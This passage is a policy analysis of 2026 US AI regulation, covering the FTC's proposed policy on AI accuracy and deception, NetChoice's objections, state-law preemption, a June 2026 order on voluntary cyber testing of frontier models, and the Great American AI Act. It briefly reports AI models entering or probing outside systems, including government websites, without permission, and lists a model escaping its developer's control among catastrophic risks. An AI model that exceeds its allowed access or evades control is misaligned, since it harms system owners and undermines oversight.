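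In June, the White House was offering Congress a deal, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Congress would block state AI laws and pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age verification. NetChoice might therefore get preemption only if it came with the kind of age checks it was fighting in court. A bipartisan House draft that month proposed a shorter, three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

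### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC (2026) released its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late, after a 2-0 vote. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC reasoned that AI companies market their systems as giving the best answers the technology allows, so consumers expect accuracy. A company that secretly trains a model to put another goal first may be deceiving them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

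Hallucinations, the false answers caused by models' technical limits, do not count as deception. A company can also pursue other goals if it tells users about them clearly and prominently. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the FTC gave little guidance on what notice would be enough.

The FTC then applied this theory to state law in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It warned that steering a model's output can be deceptive even when the company is trying to obey a state law. It cited Colorado's AI Act, which it feared would lead developers to distort accurate outputs so that results did not differ too much between protected groups. The FTC argued that federal law implicitly overrides a state law that requires deception.

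Kevin Moriarty, who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the theory gives the agency much more power over AI companies. He suggests that if general marketing contains implied promises, users might also reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. That should worry Google and Meta, which sell advertising. But in his July 31 comment for NetChoice (2026), Hedger praised the FTC for emphasizing that Section 5 already covers AI, and encouraged it to repeat the point often so that states would see less need for new laws.

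### NetChoice's objections

Hedger spent most of his comment asking the FTC to narrow the theory. He objected that the theory refers to "AI companies" without distinguishing developers, which train models, from deployers, which build products on them. In his example, a start-up chooses a model for its customer-service assistant, writes the instructions, decides what the assistant will refuse and advertises it. The developer may not know that the assistant exists. In his view, the start-up should be responsible for informing the public and needs only technical documentation from the developer. Neither company would answer for choices the other made without its knowledge and beyond its control.

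This is fair when the start-up causes the problem. But if the developer trained the model to favor certain answers and left this out of its documentation, the start-up would have the excuse that it did not know. The developer would have misled only another business, and Hedger wanted the FTC to judge deception differently when the customer is a sophisticated company. Users might then have nobody to hold responsible. His proposal also gives most of the work of informing the public to deployers, including the small firms NetChoice wants to protect.

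Hedger next argued that it is not deceptive for a model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the draft, he wrote, an accidental error is exempt, while a deliberate safety measure could lead to an investigation. He asked the FTC to exempt all good-faith measures to prevent harm, including those against child exploitation and cyberattacks. His comparison with hallucinations is weak, because the FTC exempts them for being unintentional. He argued more convincingly that people already expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime, so a refusal does not mislead them. The FTC's own test should therefore protect most refusals, but PPC Land notes that the draft does not define the line between routine safety training and ideological steering. A clear exemption would help, though Hedger's version also covers "integrity" measures, a term vague enough to include much of what the FTC wants to investigate.

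Hedger also called accuracy a poor legal standard. A model can answer "Which atoms form a water molecule?" correctly, but there is no settled answer to "How did the universe begin?" He wanted the FTC to apply Section 5 only to answers that a system presents as fact and that consumers would reasonably treat as objective truth. He warned that the federal government could otherwise become a "51st jurisdiction" imposing its own views.

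Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), went further, writing that accuracy is easy to define for a medical system with known diagnoses but makes no sense as a measure of a language model's behavior as a whole. Developers must choose which answers to reward during training, so there is no neutral version of a model to compare it with. In Moriarty's reading, however, the FTC would judge companies' claims about their models, not each answer the models give. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral but told its trainers to favor one party, the FTC could compare the advertisement with those instructions without settling any political question.

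### The First Amendment and the FTC

Hedger based his constitutional argument on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. In that case, the Supreme Court wrote that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's speech. Hedger reasoned that developers make similar editorial choices when they shape a model's answers. If the FTC penalized a company's "ideological objectives," it would be judging those choices, and the First Amendment binds the FTC as much as the states.

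But the Court did not decide in Moody whether AI outputs are speech. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human is making an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to an AI tool. The ACLU (2026) took a narrower position than Hedger, telling the FTC that the First Amendment protects only some uses of AI. A chatbot's essay on the Civil War looks much more like speech than a bank's credit score does.

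The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as neutral could not rely on Moody. Hedger's argument is stronger where the FTC infers a promise from general marketing and then demands a prominent disclaimer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare this to making a newspaper print a warning about its undisclosed ideology. They also point out that the White House framework asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies to change content for ideological reasons.

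The three groups trace the FTC's statement to Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" in government, which lists critical race theory and systemic racism among objectionable ideas. They accept that the government may be able to apply such a test to the models it buys, but not to the private market. Hedger did not mention that order in his comment, and NetChoice had not addressed the similar test in the AI Action Plan either.

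### Obeying a state law and facing a federal charge

Hedger warned that companies could be caught in a "trap" between state and federal law. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and advertises it as the most accurate available. The company finds that the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with similar records, so it adjusts the scores to comply with Colorado law. Under the FTC's theory, it may have deceived the employers who bought the software. If it removes the adjustment, Colorado's attorney general could sue, and the FTC's statement would be no defense in a Colorado court. Penalties under the state's revised law reach $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land.

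The FTC's theory assumes that the adjustment makes the ranking less accurate, which may be wrong. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that reducing bias must reduce accuracy. If the software had been marking applicants down for an early graduation date unrelated to their ability, removing that penalty would make the ranking fairer and more accurate.

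The company could also obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. This weakens the FTC's case for preemption, because the two laws would not directly conflict. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, and Moriarty both make this point. The FTC would then have to show that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called that kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

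NetChoice reached the same conclusion for other reasons. A policy statement explains how an agency plans to use its powers but lacks the force of law. Section 5 has no clause preempting state law, and since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Hedger added that the Justice Department had not argued preemption when it joined a lawsuit by xAI, a NetChoice member, against Colorado's original AI law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) confirms that the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause. The omission is only modest evidence against the FTC's theory, because the department filed its complaint in April, before the FTC had published that theory.

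Besides the exemption for safety measures, Hedger asked for these protections until Congress acts:

- The FTC would not bring deception cases against companies that comply in good faith with a state law and clearly disclose this where users access the product.
- The FTC would identify conflicting state laws in public lists before taking action, possibly by referring them to the Justice Department's task force.
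- The FTC would not apply the new policy to past conduct.

He justified the first of these by arguing that consumers expect companies to follow their state's laws. They generally do, but few people buying software know how a state law might change its results. The request also undermines the FTC's argument for preemption. If obeying Colorado's law is not deceptive, that law does not conflict with Section 5, and the FTC has no grounds to say federal law overrides it.

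As a longer-term solution, Hedger proposed that the FTC report to Congress under Section 6(f) of the FTC Act. The FTC would list conflicting state requirements, document what they cost developers and propose a national standard with an explicit preemption clause. This is a much sounder route to preemption than the policy statement, although Congress had already rejected the moratorium.

The comment is hard to reconcile with NetChoice's claim in December that the executive order "would preempt" state rules. NetChoice correctly told the FTC that "non-binding guidance cannot substitute for true legal preemption", but the same is true of an executive order that tells agencies to write guidance and file lawsuits. NetChoice may have meant in December that the order would eventually lead to preemption, but a start-up that took the announcement literally and stopped following state law could have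 faced the liability Hedger later described. His comment quotes the December statement at length but leaves out the preemption claim.

### The case for state laws

Civil-rights and consumer groups asked the FTC to withdraw its statement. They included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), eight other organizations, and the three digital-rights groups. NetChoice asked only for changes. Two months later, it asked the FTC to withdraw a different proposal, on personalized pricing, for lack of evidence of "a widespread problem", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). Hedger could have made the same objection to the AI statement, in which the FTC does not accuse any company of ideological steering. He acknowledged that the FTC was acting on Trump's explicit instructions, which may explain why he did not ask the agency to withdraw the statement.

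Defenders of state laws worry that preemption would remove existing protections before Congress replaces them. State officials do not oppose federal regulation. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

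States have also acted when federal regulators were reluctant. Moriarty writes that Utah, Texas and Arkansas accused Snap of marketing its chatbot as safe for young people when it gave advice on hiding alcohol from parents. Ferguson had opposed the FTC's decision to refer its own complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

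These cases show the value of state enforcement, but they rely on general consumer-protection laws, which the White House framework would preserve. They also support NetChoice's claim that existing law covers many AI harms. The best argument for AI-specific laws is that hidden bias, as in the mortgage example, may never lead to a case unless a state requires testing or disclosure.

### The position in late 2026

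The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal at the end of August, according to the agency's Federal Register notice, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. As of July, no federal court had ruled on its preemption theory.

The Colorado case has not settled the question either. PPC Land reports that on April 27, 2026, a federal court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the original law or any amended version until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a narrower agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC says the new version raises "many of the same concerns".

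*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. By late November, the technology industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, another technology trade association, was still asking for one national rulebook while Congress considered a federal "floor", which would set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones. Under a floor, NetChoice's start-up would still have to check the law in every state where it has customers.

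## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

While Congress debated preemption, the White House was deciding how to handle AI models that can find and exploit software security flaws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* links the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious weaknesses in cybersecurity.

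### How the order works

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

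Under the framework, a developer training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. One partner might be a power company that uses the model to repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool. The developer can refuse at any stage without a penalty. The order gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever their tests find.

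Trump also told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, whose participation is again voluntary. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to patch first. The final clause of the section on frontier models says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

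Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May. He canceled the ceremony after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft also ruled out mandatory licensing, but it allowed up to 90 days of government access, compared with 30 in the signed order. Axios reports that Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others were pushing to make it mandatory.

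### Why NetChoice expects more than a voluntary framework

NetChoice rarely voices reservations about Trump's AI orders in public, but it did so on the day he signed this one. Hedger expected a "light-touch and collaborative approach" from Trump but feared that a later administration would misuse the order's vague powers and the precedent it set. He wrote that the framework "will not remain voluntary" without action by Congress or further safeguards.

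The statement is short and leaves part of the reasoning out. In full, the argument seems to be:

1. The order gives the government a regular role in examining models before release, and its limits are vague.
2. The government can help or hurt companies in many other ways, so they may be afraid to refuse a request.
3. Earlier administrations used this kind of pressure on social media companies.
4. A later administration could therefore make companies submit their models for testing without passing a law.

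The second step comes from Hedger's October 2025 comment, which discussed the voluntary commitments AI companies made under Biden in 2023. Hedger put "voluntary" in quotation marks and wrote that the government had used its "enormous leverage" to make companies adopt progressive policies. His example was Biden's change in antitrust policy. The example shows that companies had a reason to want officials' goodwill, but not that anyone used an antitrust case to make a company sign the commitments.

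Hedger nonetheless wanted Trump to revise the commitments and seek "buy-in" from industry again. The June order comes close to that. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see the order as continuing Biden's approach, because the 2023 commitments also included safety and security tests before release.

If government leverage makes such promises involuntary, that is true under Trump as well as under future presidents. His AI Action Plan had already used federal purchasing to influence models' output. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute included Trump's order in his criticism. Lennett quotes him calling it part of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warning that officials could use open-ended orders to gain control over content.

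### What a company risks by refusing

The order contains no penalties, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. A developer that sells subscriptions to consumers could refuse and lose little. But Amazon and Google sell cloud computing, and a federal agency choosing between providers might prefer one that takes part.

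The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once many companies join. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital, and every other leading developer had offered its models for testing, the hospital's lawyers could argue that the model's developer was careless to skip the tests. DelBianco made a similar prediction about NIST guidance in 2024. His prediction is more plausible here because so few companies build these models that three or four participants could establish the norm.

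The test is also secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, Ropes & Gray notes, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. This secrecy is the best support for NetChoice's complaint about vagueness, although NetChoice's statement did not mention it.

But voluntary testing does not always become compulsory. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. According to Levi and colleagues, its arrangements with developers are still voluntary, even though the government's role there is more established.

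### Whether the no-licensing clause would hold

The clause only prevents officials from citing the order's section on frontier models as authority to require a license. Agencies keep any powers they have under existing statutes. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer under pressure from an official could not sue on the basis of the clause. A later president could revoke the whole order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

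NetChoice is therefore right that the clause offers little protection. But a later president who wanted compulsory testing would need authority from a statute with or without Trump's order, so the order would not make a mandate easier to defend in court. Biden imposed his reporting requirement through the Defense Production Act and did not need an earlier voluntary framework. Trump's order would make a mandate easier to carry out, because the government would already have a working test, staff who knew how to run it and developers used to handing over their models.

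### The record on social media

As evidence that officials will abuse the framework, Hedger cites the pressure that earlier administrations put on social media companies. In his October comment, he cites a May 2024 report in which House staff accused Biden's White House of coercing large technology companies into censorship. He cited the report for a quotation that comes from the AI commitments, and he linked to the commitments instead of the report.

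Better evidence came in August 2024, when Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. He also wrote that Meta had made the decisions to remove them itself. Two months earlier, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs could not show a close enough link between it and their own injuries. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

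Officials do press companies to do things they have no power to order, but this record does not establish how often companies give in. The record also concerns speech, where the First Amendment gives companies a defense against coercion. A developer that refused a cybersecurity test would have a weaker constitutional argument, so NetChoice's concern is somewhat more serious for AI than for social media.

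NetChoice did not describe the safeguards it wanted. A law barring agencies from considering participation in testing when they award contracts would directly address their leverage over developers and still let developers volunteer.

### The case that the order is too weak

Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite objection. According to Lennett, he said the order is voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Careless developers may be the least likely to ask for a test. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

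A government check thirty days before release may also come too late. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed several cases that month in which models had entered or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites. Some of these incidents happened during the companies' own testing, so a check shortly before release would not have prevented them.

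In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But this depended on OpenAI's own judgment, and the June order would not have stopped a competitor from releasing a similar model.

NetChoice and Sanders could both be right, because the framework may put heavy pressure on a careful company that needs federal contracts and almost none on a reckless one with private investors.

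### The two orders compared

| | Biden order, 2023 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly federal agencies, according to AGORA, but also developers of very large models and owners of large computing clusters | Federal agencies, and developers of models with advanced cyber abilities if they choose to take part |
| What is compulsory for companies | Reports on training, security and test results | Nothing |
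| What NetChoice said | A "back-door regulatory scheme" that put "any investment in AI" at risk | Probably "light-touch" under Trump, but unlikely to stay voluntary |

The two presidents' orders differed in what they required, which justifies some of the difference in NetChoice's tone. But neither president gave officials the power to block a release, and NetChoice accused only Biden of putting investments at the mercy of bureaucrats.

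### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the kind of national law NetChoice had asked for. NetChoice called it "a great start". Hedger praised its federal standard, its study of government censorship and its focus on punishing people who misuse AI rather than the developers. But he objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he said could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records.

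NetChoice had wanted Congress to keep the June framework voluntary, but the draft would require audits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden used. Licensed private auditors would check whether developers of these models followed the law and adequately managed catastrophic risks. These risks include a model helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

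Hedger's reference to "entrepreneurs" is misleading, because the draft's definition of a frontier developer excludes any company with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year. It also excludes a start-up that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model. His concern about trade secrets is fairer, because auditors would need to examine a developer's safeguards and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyze the auditors' reports. Hedger did not propose confidentiality rules or say which data-sharing requirements he meant.

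He could also have criticized the standard that auditors would apply. Under the draft, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about a new model, because both its benefits and its catastrophic risks are hard to estimate.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google and Meta, both NetChoice members, agreed to outside audits in a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Trump also signed an order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). In October, the Washington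 Examiner reported that he had announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

NetChoice would get only part of the preemption it wanted in return for the audits. The draft would preempt only state laws on developing AI models, and only for three years, so a Denver employer that screens applicants with AI would probably still have to follow Colorado's law.

In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, Ben Winters called the proposed system "weak and convoluted" and said it would let AI companies act "with impunity" while often preventing states from protecting their residents. He wanted Congress to abandon the draft and pass bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, dangerous chatbots and surveillance pricing.

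"With impunity" is hard to reconcile with compulsory audits, and the draft includes provisions on AI fraud. But Winters is right that the audits would do little about everyday harms. A chatbot could cause a tragedy by giving a teenager dangerous advice, and that would fall far short of the draft's definition of catastrophic risk. A safety group quoted by Roll Call had a different objection, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

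Lawmakers have since moved parts of the draft separately. In June, the House Science Committee approved a measure on the federal AI center and several related bills, according to Roll Call (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the section on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill keeps the independent audits and sets a uniform national standard for reporting catastrophic risks, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. It could therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which the June draft would have missed.

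LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in early September, and it appears not to have advanced since. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).
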